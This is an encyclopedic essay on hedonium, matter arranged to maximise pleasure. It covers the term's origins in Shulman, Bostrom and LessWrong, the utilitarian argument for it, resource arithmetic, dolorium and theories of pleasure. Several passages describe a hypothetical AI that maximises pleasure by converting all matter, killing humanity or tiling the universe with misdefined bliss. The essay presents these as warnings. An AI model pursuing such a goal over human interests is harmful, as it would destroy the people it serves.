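# Hedonium: the maximisation of pleasure and its distance from human concerns

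## What hedonium means and where the idea came from

Hedonium is a hypothetical form of matter organised to produce the most pleasure for a given amount of resources. Nobody has a design for it. A universe full of hedonium would consist of processes that feel intense pleasure and do nothing else. It would contain no conversations, no children growing up, and quite possibly no creature able to remember the previous moment.

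The idea belongs to ethics and the theory of value. If pleasure is the only thing good in itself, if more of it is always better, and if it makes no difference who or what feels it, then a universe full of hedonium is the best possible outcome. Such a universe would contain almost nothing that people now live for. Some writers accept that conclusion, while others think it shows that at least one premise is wrong.

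### Pleasure, value and totals

"Hedonism" covers several claims. The one that leads towards hedonium is that only pleasure is good in itself and only pain is bad in itself. In the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism*, a thing has non-instrumental value if and only if it is an instance of pleasure. Non-instrumental value is the value a thing has apart from anything it causes or prevents. On this view, a friendship is worth the pleasure in it plus the pleasure it leads to, so one that never gave anybody a good moment would be worth nothing. Philosophers use "pleasure" broadly here, to include relief, gratitude and tranquillity as well as ecstasy.

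Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of modern utilitarianism, opened his main work by asserting both this view and a psychological one, that pleasure and pain govern everything we do. Hedonism about value could be true even if the psychological claim is false. A father may act purely for his daughter's sake, and a hedonist can still hold that whatever good he does lies in how somebody ends up feeling.

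The valence of an experience is how good or bad it feels to whoever has it. A toothache has negative valence, a warm bath has positive valence, and the sight of a blank wall has almost none. According to the simplest form of hedonism, the value of an experience depends only on its valence and how long it lasts, so an hour with a great novel and an hour in the bath are equally valuable if they feel equally good.

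Adding up such hours requires a unit, which philosophers call the hedon. The AI Alignment Forum's *Hedon* gives an example in which an ice cream cone might yield 3 hedons and solving a very hard logic puzzle 15, while the frustration along the way might take away 20. The puzzle then comes to minus 5, so the ice cream gives more pleasure overall. The numbers are invented because hedons have no standard metric. Whether such a unit exists is disputed, and every claim about "the most" pleasure depends on the answer.

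Hedonistic total utilitarianism is the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, whoever or whatever feels it. Ten people with 5 hedons (units of pleasure) each have a total of 50, while a hundred people with 1 hedon each have a total of 100. On this view the larger population is the better outcome, even though everyone in it is worse off than anyone in the smaller one. The hedons need not belong to people, animals, or anything with a life in the ordinary sense.

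Hedonism about what is good does not by itself imply that anyone should maximise pleasure. An egoist can be a hedonist and care only about his own pleasure. Another hedonist might believe that people have rights that nobody may override for any amount of pleasure. She could agree that a universe of hedonium would hold more value than ours and still refuse to build it over the objections of those who live here. Utilitarians reject that position because they hold that we ought to bring about the best outcome we can. A hedonist needs this further premise to conclude that creating hedonium is a duty as well as very good.

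Computronium is matter organised to compute as efficiently as possible. If engineers took an asteroid apart and rebuilt it as processors that no rearrangement could improve, the result would be computronium. The term is relevant to hedonium because many who write about hedonium assume that a computer running the right program could have experiences. If they are right, hardware can produce pleasure, and one can ask how much pleasure a given amount of hardware can produce.

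### How the definitions differ

The word hedonium arose from the question in the title of a blog post, *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (Shulman, 2012). Carl Shulman, who writes about the long-term prospects of civilisation, published the post on 24 March 2012 and defined hedonium as computronium "optimized to produce maximum pleasure per unit of energy". He called its counterpart, computronium optimised to produce the most pain, dolorium. His definition of hedonium is a ratio, and its scale, "hedons per joule" or "hedons per computation", could in principle be used to rank any device or animal.

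In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, dropped the reference to computing and described hedonium as matter arranged in whatever way best generates pleasurable experience. He imagined an AI with hedonism as its final goal that turns matter into computronium and runs euphoric digital minds on it, leaving out every faculty that pleasure doesn't require. Computronium is only a means in this example, and if living tissue generated pleasure better, it would be hedonium instead.

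The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out how to do the most good. Its entry *Hedonium* cites Bostrom's page and defines hedonium on a larger scale, as an arrangement of "the universe's resources". Read literally, this definition rules out a kilogram of hedonium, which both Shulman and Bostrom allow.

The wiki on LessWrong, a forum devoted to reasoning and artificial intelligence, defines hedonium differently, as "a homogeneous substance with limited consciousness" in a constant state of supreme bliss. A more recent EA Forum post, *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, similarly describes a mind with only what it needs for happy experience, produced with as few resources as possible.

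Shulman and Bostrom define hedonium by its aim and leave its form open, while the LessWrong definition describes it as uniform, dim and unchanging. That may well be the right forecast of what a maximiser would make, because if one design yields more pleasure per joule than any other, a maximiser has every reason to copy it without end. But the most efficient pleasure might turn out to depend on memory or on contrast between better and worse moments. The best use of a joule would then be a fairly elaborate mind, which would count as hedonium under Shulman and Bostrom's definition but not under LessWrong's. Since much of the distaste for hedonium is distaste for sameness and vacancy, it is safer to define it by its aim and to argue separately about what it would be like.

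The choice of resource also matters. Shulman counts energy, but a builder might be shorter of matter or time, and the design that produces the most pleasure per joule may not produce the most per kilogram. For example, a slow machine that wastes almost no heat could use little energy but need an enormous amount of material. "The most pleasure for the resources used" therefore describes several different targets until somebody states which resource is scarce.

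### Utilitronium, orgasmium and wireheading

Hedonium overlaps with an older word, utilitronium, which the AI Alignment Forum's *Utilitronium* describes as relatively homogeneous matter "optimized for maximum utility". What it consists of depends on whose utility is being maximised. For a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of a powerful AI with one trivial goal, utilitronium is paperclips, which feel nothing. For a preference utilitarian, who thinks the good is the satisfaction of preferences, it would be matter arranged to satisfy as many preferences as possible. For a hedonistic utilitarian, it is hedonium. *Utilitronium* adds that no homogeneous arrangement of matter is optimal for more complex values. Someone who values knowledge, friendship and pleasure together would therefore have no single ideal material to fill a universe with.

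Not everyone follows this usage. David Pearce, the British philosopher most closely associated with the word "utilitronium", defines it as "matter and energy optimised for raw bliss", which is the same thing as hedonium. Pearce became known for *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a 1995 manifesto for abolishing suffering through biotechnology. According to the EA Forum's *David Pearce*, he and Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998. In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss*, Pearce (2019) argues that classical utilitarians seem committed to turning all the matter and energy they can reach into utilitronium. Self-replicating probes would spread the conversion outwards at close to the speed of light, and the "shockwave" is its advancing front.

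It is hard to establish whether Pearce coined "utilitronium". The essay is undated, and 2019 is the year of a reposting. *Social Media Pre-2014* (Pearce, 2013) collects Facebook posts from 2012 and 2013 that use the word, but it was already in use before then. The revision history at LessWrong (2010) shows that a user created a wiki page for utilitronium on 7 June 2010, noting that the concept already appeared in comments on the site and was hard to find elsewhere. An early version of that page also contained almost the whole idea of hedonium, nearly two years before Shulman's post. It described computronium that simulates minds having the highest pleasure possible as a likely form of utilitronium for a classical utilitarian.

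The term "orgasmium" is older still. *In Praise of Boredom* (Yudkowsky, January 2009) uses it without defining it, so Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI who founded LessWrong, presumably expected his readers to know it. He was arguing that a taste for steady novelty is a human value that other intelligent beings might lack. He suggested that aliens with no fear of a simple and repetitive life might "just collapse themselves into orgasmium".

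The LessWrong wiki had a page for orgasmium, which for a while only redirected readers to utilitronium. The editors' reasons for separating the two appear in a January 2011 exchange on the old discussion page, preserved at LessWrong. One contributor objected that utilitronium need not be sentient, whereas orgasmium is matter that has experiences. Vladimir Nesov, another editor, agreed but specified that orgasmium experiences bliss, since utility is not necessarily something anyone experiences. The page was later renamed "Hedonium", with "orgasmium" kept as an alternative name. The two words now mean the same thing, though the older one, "orgasmium", refers to sex, which has no special place in the theory.

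Hedonium differs from wireheading, in which the reward system of an existing person's or animal's brain is stimulated directly, for example through an electrode. That brain evolved to find food and mates, and it still has its memories and a body to keep alive. It spends most of its energy on things unrelated to pleasure, so a wirehead is an inefficient way to turn energy into pleasure. Hedonium includes only what pleasure needs, and it need not come from anyone's brain. The ethical questions therefore differ. Wireheading raises the question of what has become of somebody's life. Since no life is lost when hedonium is made from bare rock, the questions there are whether it is worth having and what else the rock might have been used for.

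Hedonium and constant stimulation of the reward system can overlap, since Shulman mentions that some agents who seek their own pleasure might turn themselves into hedonium. Pearce would rather work for a different future, which he calls gradients of intelligent bliss. Minds in that future would still have better and worse moments and could learn from the difference, but their worst moments would be richer than our best. He thinks constant stimulation of the reward system destroys intelligence because it is uniformly rewarding. Hedonium would have the same defect if it were uniform, but it would have nothing to apply intelligence to.

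### What people use the word for

Some people hope for hedonium. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay on boredom replied that he saw no reason not to collapse into orgasmium, at least once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere. Pearce asks whether it is really so outrageous to see the history of life on Earth as a set of stepping stones to "cosmic nirvana". His own position is more guarded. He is a negative utilitarian, who gives priority to ending suffering, and in a text on his website, HedWeb, he argues in favour of that view that it does not oblige a future superintelligence to wipe out a happy civilisation with a shockwave.

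*illusionists should try to build hedonium* makes a smaller, more practical case. Its author claims only that happiness is good, other things being equal, and that we should make a lot of it if we can do so cheaply and without giving up much else, and does not want to fill the universe with anything. Illusionism is the view that experiences are real but lack the private, ineffable character that many philosophers attribute to them, so a pleasure is a certain state of a physical system. If illusionism is right, which the author considers about 60% likely, there is no barrier in principle to building hedonium, but it would take detailed research into what pleasure consists of. That research would be long, and the author concedes that neuroscience is far behind what it requires.

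Other writers use hedonium as a warning about simple goals. The LessWrong editors point out that an AI built to "maximize happiness" might tile the universe with hedonium, and people who find that prospect repugnant cite it as evidence that human values do not all reduce to happiness. *Not for the Sake of Pleasure Alone*, an essay on LessWrong, similarly concludes that nobody can make an AI safe just by programming it to maximise pleasure. This warning persuades only people who already think that a universe of hedonium would be a loss.

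Bostrom's example raises another worry that should trouble committed hedonists too. His AI takes every computational shortcut that does not spoil the pleasure "according to its definition of pleasure". If that definition is slightly wrong, the AI may fill the galaxy with something that meets the definition but feels nothing.

The third use involves neither hope nor alarm. Shulman wanted to know how a hedonistic utilitarian should value the long-term future, for instance when asking how bad it would be if an asteroid killed everyone tomorrow. His answer was that life as we know it produces pleasure and pain at a very low density compared with what technology could achieve. If a civilisation that had colonised the galaxy spent even a modest share of its resources on hedonium or dolorium, everything else would be negligible in the sum. The estimate then shrinks to

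net pleasure ≈ (expected hedonium × *H*) − (expected dolorium × *D*)

where *H* is the pleasure that a unit of resources yields as hedonium and *D* the pain that it yields as dolorium. Shulman expected the two rates to be equal, though Simon Knutsson replied that this leaves out the cost of making the hardware, which might be lower for pain. Trammell (2019), in *The potatium shockwave*, used the same two substances to compare ways in which self-replicating robots might settle space.

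People can use hedonium as a yardstick without wanting it, but the estimate assumes that someone will make it in large quantities. A commenter under Shulman's post doubted this, arguing that if colonisation is a competition, lineages that devote their resources to reproducing will crowd out those that devote them to bliss, and both terms of the formula could be tiny. In that case, the ordinary minds that Shulman left out would make up most of the total.

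## How maximising total pleasure leads to hedonium

A hedonistic total utilitarian does not start out wanting hedonium. He wants the greatest sum of pleasure minus pain, and he arrives at hedonium by asking how to get it. The argument has five premises:

1. Only its valence, and how long it lasts, makes an experience good or bad.
2. The values of separate experiences add up to a total.
3. The total has no ceiling, and each extra hedon adds as much value as the last.
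4. It makes no difference who or what has the experience.
5. The resources for producing experiences are limited.

Suppose a builder has a fixed amount *R* of some resource and can spend it on many kinds of process that feel pleasure. A process that yields pleasure *p* at a cost of *c* has an efficiency of *p/c*. However the builder mixes different processes, the total cannot exceed *R* times the efficiency of the best one, and it reaches that figure only if the whole of *R* goes into the best one. So

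greatest possible value = *R* × (highest *p/c*)

The builder cannot change *R* and can only improve *p/c*. A faculty that uses resources but adds no pleasure raises *c* without changing *p*, so the builder removes it.

Faculties that add pleasure may also have to go. Suppose a process yields 10 hedons for 2 joules, or 5 hedons per joule. Adding memory uses another joule and yields 3 more hedons, because the process can now enjoy looking back. The process is happier, with 13 hedons, but its efficiency falls to 4.3 hedons per joule. The extra joule would have produced 5 hedons if it had gone into more of the simple process, so the builder should keep memory only if it adds more than 5 hedons for that joule.

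Part of this reasoning applies to any view on which value is linear, meaning that twice the resources give twice the value. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that on such a view one can divide the universe into parcels of space and time, each of which contributes to the total independently of the rest. Some arrangement of resources must then give the most value per unit, and the best future repeats that arrangement as often as possible. It might be a planet with a history lasting an epoch, or something brief and simple. If pleasure is the only thing of value, the arrangement to repeat is whichever gives the most pleasure per unit of resources.

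### If one of the premises is false

The obvious way to resist this argument is to deny that only valence counts. In *Lopsided Lives* (2017), Theron Pummer discusses lives that contain the same amount of hedonic goodness but differ in other things, such as knowledge and friendship. A hedonist has to call those lives equally good, but a pluralist, who thinks pleasure is one good among several, does not. On the pluralist's view, memory and perception can be worth the resources they use because they make knowledge possible, even if they add no pleasure.

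But pluralism alone does not rule out hedonium. If value is simply pleasure plus knowledge, the builder should put everything into whichever good produces more value per unit of resources, and if that is pleasure, the result is hedonium. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on utilitronium denies that any homogeneous matter could be best for complex values, but this is true only if total value is not a simple sum. Each good might add less value the more of it there is, or the value of one good might depend on the others. Forethought models this dependence by treating the value of a future as the product of factors such as happiness, autonomy and diversity. If any factor is close to zero, the product is too, so a galaxy of identical blissful processes would be worth very little.

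A hedonist could also say that pleasure counts only as part of something like a life. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an anonymous post on the EA Forum, grants that this would avoid the conclusion that we should create hedonium. But it expresses doubt that a hedonist can stop there, because any reason for requiring a life would suggest that something about lives besides pleasure is good. The restriction might also have the awkward result of excluding some animals' pleasures, if only beings with beliefs and desires count.

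Other philosophers hold that the pleasures of different individuals do not add up, because nobody feels the total. On this view, a billion copies of a blissful process are no better than one. The builder would need some other aim, such as making the happiest being as happy as possible, and might put all of *R* into a single enormous mind.

A ceiling on value has less predictable effects. Forethought estimates that our descendants could affect 20 billion galaxies. If value is linear, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, assuming that nobody puts the other galaxies to very good use. If value levels off as resources grow, the same society might already be close to the maximum, and there would be little reason to convert anything into hedonium. But if the ceiling applies to the value of the whole universe, including everything beyond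 our reach, humanity can change the total only slightly. Over such a small range the value curve is almost straight, so the practical advice is the same as for linear value. A ceiling on the difference that humanity makes would change the advice. Even then, if good and bad things have separate ceilings, a civilisation that has nearly reached the limit for good things would gain almost nothing from more hedonium and a great deal from removing any remaining suffering.

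The fourth premise implies that everyone who feels pleasure is interchangeable. A commenter on the anonymous post distinguishes what he calls utility fundamentalism, the view that happiness itself matters, from welfarism, the view that individuals matter and happiness matters because it makes their lives better. A strict welfarist might add that only individuals who already exist have a moral claim on us, so turning bare rock into hedonium would benefit nobody. A welfarist who also counts benefits to beings we might create must again compare efficiencies, unless a stripped-down process doesn't count as an individual.

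If resources were unlimited, the builder could give every process a language and a library without reducing total pleasure. The totals would then be infinite, however, and "the greatest sum" would no longer pick out one outcome. The premise that resources are limited looks safe, since only so many galaxies are within reach. But it also assumes that *R*, the amount of resources, stays the same whatever the builder makes. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* imagines God promising extra resources to anyone who produces happy human beings with bodies. Making people might then produce the most pleasure. More realistically, minds that can mine, repair and defend things increase *R*, and a maximiser would keep such workers for as long as they brought in more resources than they used.

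### What an optimiser would drop or share

Bostrom's pleasure-maximising AI saves computing power in several ways. For example, it might simulate only reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, language and executive function (the capacity for planning and self-control).

Memory seems the hardest of these to do without, because so many pleasures refer to the past. The anonymous post responds with the example of a marriage proposal. A builder could simulate the state of mind of a man about to propose, then his experience of hearing her say yes, and run those few seconds in a loop. This takes far less computation than simulating the whole courtship each time. The man's joy presumably depends on his seeming to remember the courtship, so some trace of it has to be there when the loop begins, but the process never needs to form a new memory.

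The builder would leave out perception for a similar reason. If the pleasure of lying on a warm beach consists in certain brain activity, the builder can produce that activity without a beach or eyes. The builder would also leave out executive function, because a process that never has to choose doesn't need it.

Language is useful only in company, and simulating minds that interact takes more computation than simulating them alone. The post compares a simulated society with *World of Warcraft*, an online game whose server has to tell each player what everybody nearby is doing. A hundred players scattered across the map need a hundred connections to the server. A hundred players in one place form 4,950 pairs, and players complain of delays once more than about fifty others are on screen. In a simulated village, each mind would also need a mental picture of its neighbours. A thousand castaways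 living alone, with only trees and rocks to think about, might need much less computation than a village of a thousand. Even if the castaways were less happy, the builder could simulate more of them with the same resources. The author sees little reason to expect them to be less happy, since the builder could set their mood directly.

Bostrom's other ways to save resources concern how the AI runs what remains. It could simulate minds in coarse outline instead of neuron by neuron, much as a weather forecaster tracks pressure and wind rather than single molecules. This would not reduce the pleasure if valence depends only on the outline. The AI could also replace recurring computations with a lookup table, which stores answers so that they don't have to be worked out again. A table saves energy but takes up storage, so it would be a poor choice for an AI that was short of matter.

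Finally, many minds could share most of their underlying machinery. If each of a thousand minds shared 99% of its machinery with all the others and had 1% to itself, together they would need about 11 times as much machinery as one mind (0.99 + 1,000 × 0.01), instead of 1,000 times as much. This saving helps to maximise total pleasure only if minds that share machinery still count as separate minds.

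### Human lives as a source of pleasure

Writers on the far future usually picture it as full of happy lives. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future* gives several examples, including a paper in which Bostrom seems to treat the greatest well-being and the greatest number of worthwhile lives as one aim. The author argues that these aims coincide only for now. Everything that can now feel pleasure is an organism with a life, so anyone who wants more pleasure has to improve lives or create new ones. Once engineers can produce pleasure in other ways, the best way will depend on what pleasure requires and which method needs the least computation.

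Neither consideration favours human beings. Evolution shaped us to leave descendants, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if this had also made us the most efficient generators of pleasure. The author allows that pleasure might require consciousness, and that consciousness might require a sense of oneself as lasting through time, or beliefs that change with the evidence. It may also be that only living tissue can feel anything. In any of these cases, something fairly like a human life might be efficient, though the author thinks this unlikely.

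The argument gives good reason to doubt that the best design is human, but much less reason to think that it is simple. One commenter, a hedonistic utilitarian, expects the pleasure a mind can feel to grow faster than the computing resources it uses. He imagines a future of interconnected minds that grow and have immensely rich experiences, though he agrees that they probably wouldn't live much like people on Earth.

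A little algebra shows how much depends on his guess. Suppose a mind that uses *c* units of resource feels pleasure in proportion to *c*<sup>*a*</sup>. A builder with *R* units can make *R/c* such minds, so the total pleasure is proportional to *R* × *c*<sup>*a*−1</sup>. If *a* is less than 1, the total grows as *c* shrinks, so the builder should make the smallest minds that can feel anything. If *a* is more than 1, the builder should make a few minds as large as physics allows. With 100 units of resource and *a* = 2, one large mind gives 100² = 10,000 units of pleasure, while a hundred one-unit minds give 100. With *a* = ½, the large mind gives only 10 and the small ones give 100. Nobody knows what *a* is, or whether pleasure follows any such rule.

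### Energy, matter and time

Shulman measures pleasure per unit of energy. Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, instead defines hedonium as the configuration of matter with the most pleasure "per kilogram and second". He gives this definition in passing while discussing Bostrom's example in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021).

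Two hypothetical machines each weigh a kilogram. The fast one produces 10 hedons a second and draws 10 watts, which is 1 hedon per joule. The slow one produces 2 hedons a second and draws half a watt, which is 4 hedons per joule. The slow machine is the better candidate for hedonium by Shulman's measure, and the fast one is better by Häggström's.

A builder who is short of both energy and matter should use both machines. With 120 watts and 50 kilograms, he has enough power for 12 fast machines, which produce 120 hedons a second, or enough matter for 50 slow ones, which produce 100. If he builds 10 fast machines and 40 slow ones, he uses all the power and matter and gets 180 hedons a second. The formula with a single *R* is therefore a simplification, and the ideal material need not be uniform, although it could still be described as a five-kilogram bundle of one fast machine and four slow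 ones, repeated ten times.

When energy is the only limit, rough numbers are easy to work out. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and the Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10<sup>26</sup> watts. The illustration below rests on these assumptions:

- The builder captures all of the Sun's output and loses none of it to construction, cooling or bodies.
- A happy brain, living or simulated, uses 20 watts.
- Some stripped-down process gives as much pleasure as a happy brain for a thousandth of the energy, or 0.02 watts. This figure is invented.
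- The pleasures of separate processes add up.

The Sun could then power 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> happy brains at once, more than two million billion for every person now alive. If the builder ran the stripped-down process instead, the Sun could power 1.9 × 10<sup>28</sup> copies of it. Matching the pleasure of eight billion happy people this way would take 160 megawatts, the output of a small power station.

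Suppose a civilisation spends 99% of the Sun's output on happy brains and 1% on the stripped-down process. The 1% produces about ten times as much pleasure as the 99%. A builder who gave everything to happy brains would lose 99.9% of the pleasure available. This sort of calculation is behind Shulman's view, in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, that even computronium built for other purposes would seem to matter far less than hedonium. *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (Häggström, 2014) quotes a passage in which Bostrom observes that simulating an existing human brain is not the most efficient way to make pleasure, and infers that an AI set on maximising pleasure would probably kill us all.

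The result depends on the factor of a thousand, which is invented. If the true figure were 2, happy brains would produce half of the available pleasure. Forethought expects the best uses of resources to be far better than almost all others, and mentions a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This is weak support for a factor of a thousand, because respondents rated intensity from memory and the survey did not measure how much energy the brain used for either experience.

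### Dolorium and the claim that *H* equals *D*

The same reasoning applies to pain. Someone who wanted as much pain as possible from each joule would remove the same faculties and end up with dolorium. A commenter under Shulman's post suggests that if powerful groups want hedonium, their rivals can extort resources from them by threatening to make dolorium. The futures with the most hedonium might then also have the most dolorium. Another reader wondered whether such threats would be more common than promises of extreme pleasure.

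Shulman's formula for net pleasure is (hedonium × *H*) − (dolorium × *D*), where *H* and *D* are the pleasure and pain produced per unit of energy. The result depends heavily on whether *H* and *D* are equal. Suppose a civilisation puts 60 units of energy into hedonium and 40 into dolorium. If *H* = *D*, the balance is 20*H*, which is positive. If a unit of energy produces twice as much pain as pleasure, so that *D* = 2*H*, the balance is 60*H* − 80*H*, or −20*H*, and on hedonistic total utilitarianism it would have been better if the galaxy had stayed empty. When *H* and *D* are equal, net pleasure is positive as long as there is more hedonium than dolorium, and Shulman thinks that even quite weak benevolence could bring that about.

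In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman argues that they are, because he sees no reason for a difference. A feeling may have to be open to conscious reflection, or to affect memory and decisions, but any such requirement would apply equally to pleasure and pain. A deadly injury may hurt a human more than an orgasm pleases, but Shulman attributes this to evolution. An animal loses far more offspring by dying than it gains by mating once, so natural selection favoured animals that felt injury more intensely than sexual pleasure. Hedonium doesn't have to guide an animal's behaviour, so its builder can set pleasure to the maximum.

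Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so we should not expect painful and pleasant mental states to be equally common. He added that horrific pain is easy to cause by stimulating peripheral nerves, while neuroscience suggests that pleasure is hard to induce. Shulman replied that he had already set aside these evolutionary arguments, so Gwern restated his point in terms of entropy, roughly the number of ways a system's parts can be arranged without changing its overall state. He argued that a body can break down in many more ways than it can work well. If pleasure goes with rare, orderly states, he concluded, it will always take more resources to create and maintain than pain.

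Shulman replied that pain accompanies breakdown in animals because evolution linked the two, and that an artificial mind need not have the same link. He also used evolution to explain why pain is easy to cause. Damage happens at a particular spot, where a nerve can detect it, whereas good fortune is harder to recognise, so the nervous system triggers pain more directly than pleasure.

Gwern then asked whether they were discussing minds cut off from the world or minds in touch with it. A mind that wants the world to be a certain way, and has true information about it, can be satisfied only if somebody makes the world that way, which takes resources. That is a fair point about minds with goals, but hedonium needs no information about anything outside itself. Shulman has the better argument here, though he has only removed some reasons for thinking that pain takes fewer resources to produce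 than pleasure. He hasn't shown that they take the same amount.

In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the “evolutionary asymmetry objection” against suffering-focused ethics*, Magnus Vinding largely accepts the evolutionary story. He agrees that, from moment to moment, avoiding the worst outcomes probably mattered more for our ancestors than attaining the best. But Shulman expects *H* to equal *D* "by symmetry", and Vinding finds no defence of that symmetry. One alternative is that we act to satisfy needs and cravings, so no state is better than perfect contentment. Some followers of the ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus similarly held that no pleasure is greater than the complete absence of pain.

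If they were right, *H* would be zero. Hedonium would be no better than the rock it replaced, and the best a builder could do would be to prevent pain. In a footnote, Häggström describes a bleaker possibility in which all sentient beings suffer more than they enjoy and evolution has deluded us about our own happiness. The highest possible total is then zero, and a maximiser would reach it by exterminating them all. The derivation of hedonium thus has an unstated premise that at least one process contains more pleasure than pain.

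Most people would say they know from experience that pleasure is more than relief from a need, but reports conflict. Vinding cites the meditator Roger Thisdell, who reports many states of unusual bliss and still denies that pleasure exists as a positive state. Forethought quotes Dostoevsky, who wrote that one could give up ten years of life for a few seconds of the happiness he felt before his epileptic seizures. Ordinary pleasures look like better evidence than either report. A good joke can delight someone who felt no need a moment before, and an Epicurean has to explain that delight as relief from an unnoticed need.

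The Center for Reducing Suffering also objects on moral grounds, and this objection would hold even if pleasure and pain took equal resources to produce. Shulman writes that very intense pleasures could be combined with great pains into a whole that is "satisfying on balance". Vinding asks whom it satisfies, given that the beings in pain may think no pleasure elsewhere could make up for their suffering. Shulman had tried to separate such moral questions from the engineering, so that someone who cares more about pain can accept that *H* = *D* and give the dolorium term extra weight. He suspected that people who do so are misled by never having felt pleasure as intense as hedonium's. Vinding answers that they have never felt the worst pain either. For anyone who thinks that happiness can never outweigh extreme suffering, no finite weight is large enough, and the amount of hedonium does not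 matter while there is any such suffering to prevent.

### The missing unit

All of this arithmetic assumes that hedons can be counted. Moen (2012), in *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, asks whether pleasures belong on one scale. The taste of ice cream, the feeling of being loved and the excitement of a detective story differ in many ways but seem to share a positive buzz, which suggests that they do. Many philosophers deny that there is any such common quality. Derek Parfit, for example, found none shared by the pleasures of quenching a strong thirst, listening to music and knowing that one's child is happy. If he is right, "the most pleasure" may not be a single target, and a builder of hedonium might have to choose between maximising the pleasure of music and that of a quenched thirst.

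On one account of pleasure, pleasures are the experiences we want to have. Ole Martin Moen thinks this gets the explanation backwards, since we want pancakes because they taste pleasant. As Moen reads him, Bentham thought that each experience comes with a separate feeling of pleasure or pain that varies only in amount. But someone who jams a finger does not notice a neutral sensation and a separate pain. Moen himself thinks pleasure and pain are the two ends of a dimension along which experiences vary. He borrows the philosopher Shelly Kagan's comparison of pleasantness to the volume of a sound. Sounds as different as a trumpet and a waterfall can still be compared by loudness.

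If pleasure is a dimension along which experiences vary, as loudness is for sounds, then someone building hedonium has one thing to maximise, but there is a limit to how far they can simplify the process that produces it. On this view, there can be no pleasure without a pleasant experience, just as there can be no volume without a sound, so hedonium would have to taste, hear or feel something. Total utilitarianism also requires amounts of pleasure that can be added together, and a common dimension does not supply a unit for doing so. We can rank sounds by loudness, for example, but two equally loud violins do not sound twice as loud as one.

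Knutsson (2017) thinks Shulman's question of whether pain and pleasure are equally energy-efficient may have no meaning until somebody specifies what amounts of each to compare. He likens it to asking whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. One could call a unit of fear a "fearon" and a unit of pride a "pridon", but nobody could say which took more joules to produce without knowing what counts as one of each.

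One candidate for the unit in the literature is the just noticeable difference, the smallest change in pleasure that a subject can detect. Knutsson can picture an experiment in which people report such differences for moderate pleasures. It is much less clear how the experiment would work for a fish, let alone for hardware that nobody has built. The unit might also measure the wrong thing. If a machine were designed to pass through as many noticeable differences as possible, we might not think it felt more than a human does, and Knutsson suggests that some of us would think it had cheated.

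Shulman would measure the choices that agents make and the number of neurons, or their equivalents, involved in each feeling. Knutsson replies that to compare the neurons behind equal amounts of pleasure and pain, one must already know which amounts are equal. The only choices on record are those of humans and other animals, and Shulman doesn't explain how they support *H* = *D*. If, as he holds, evolution has skewed our sense of how good pleasure can be compared with how bad pain can be, the same skew should affect the choices we make between them.

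The lack of a unit weakens the derivation less than it weakens the claim that *H* equals *D*. If two versions of the same process feel exactly the same and one uses half the energy, a builder can tell that it is more efficient without knowing how many hedons either contains. Many of Bostrom's shortcuts are of this kind, provided that they leave the feeling unchanged. The builder does need a unit to compare different feelings, or pleasure with pain.

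Hedonistic utilitarians want the greatest sum of pleasure, and Knutsson points out that this may not involve the greatest intensity. If a joule can produce either one experience of 100 hedons or 150 experiences of 1 hedon each, they have to choose the 150 weaker ones. The material with the most pleasure per joule might therefore feel only a faint contentment, although Shulman writes of setting pleasure to the maximum and LessWrong's definition of hedonium specifies supreme bliss.

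## Whether a stripped-down process could feel pleasure, and whether copies add up

A process that feels pleasure will stop feeling anything if a builder removes too much of it. How much the builder can remove depends on what pleasure is, and the main theories disagree about how much of a mind a process needs to feel it.

### What pleasure might consist of

A hot tub, a crossword puzzle and a standing ovation all give pleasure, though they hardly feel alike. In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, the philosopher Chris Heathwood (2006) uses the term "heterogeneity problem" for the task of explaining what makes them all pleasures. One solution is the felt-quality theory, on which pleasure is something we feel directly. It may be a distinctive feeling that the tub and the puzzle both cause, or a tone that other sensations have, which Moen compares to the volume of a sound.

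If pleasure is a distinctive feeling, hedonium could be a very simple process consisting only of that feeling, with no wishes, beliefs or sense of itself. If pleasure is instead a tone that other experiences have, a bare sensation of pleasant warmth would be enough. Either way, the process must be able to feel something, and nobody knows how complex it has to be to do that.

Heathwood rejects the felt-quality theory because he finds no one feeling common to every pleasure. He also thinks the theory doesn't explain why pleasure and pain are opposites. Middle C on a piano and F sharp on a banjo sound different without being opposites, and two feelings could differ in the same way. Someone who thinks of pleasure as a tone can reply that pleasure and pain are the two ends of one dimension. The first objection is harder to answer because it rests on what people notice when they attend to their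 pleasures, and their reports differ.

On the theory that Heathwood prefers, a sensation is a pleasure because the person who has it wants to be having it for its own sake. Wanting it for some further reason is not enough. Someone who cleans a cut with rubbing alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting is not a pleasure. Someone drinking a beer, however, may want the taste for no further reason.

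If Heathwood is right, a bare feeling cannot be hedonium. The same warmth might be a pleasure to one subject but not to another who had no desire for it. The smallest possible hedonium would need both a sensation and a subject able to want it.

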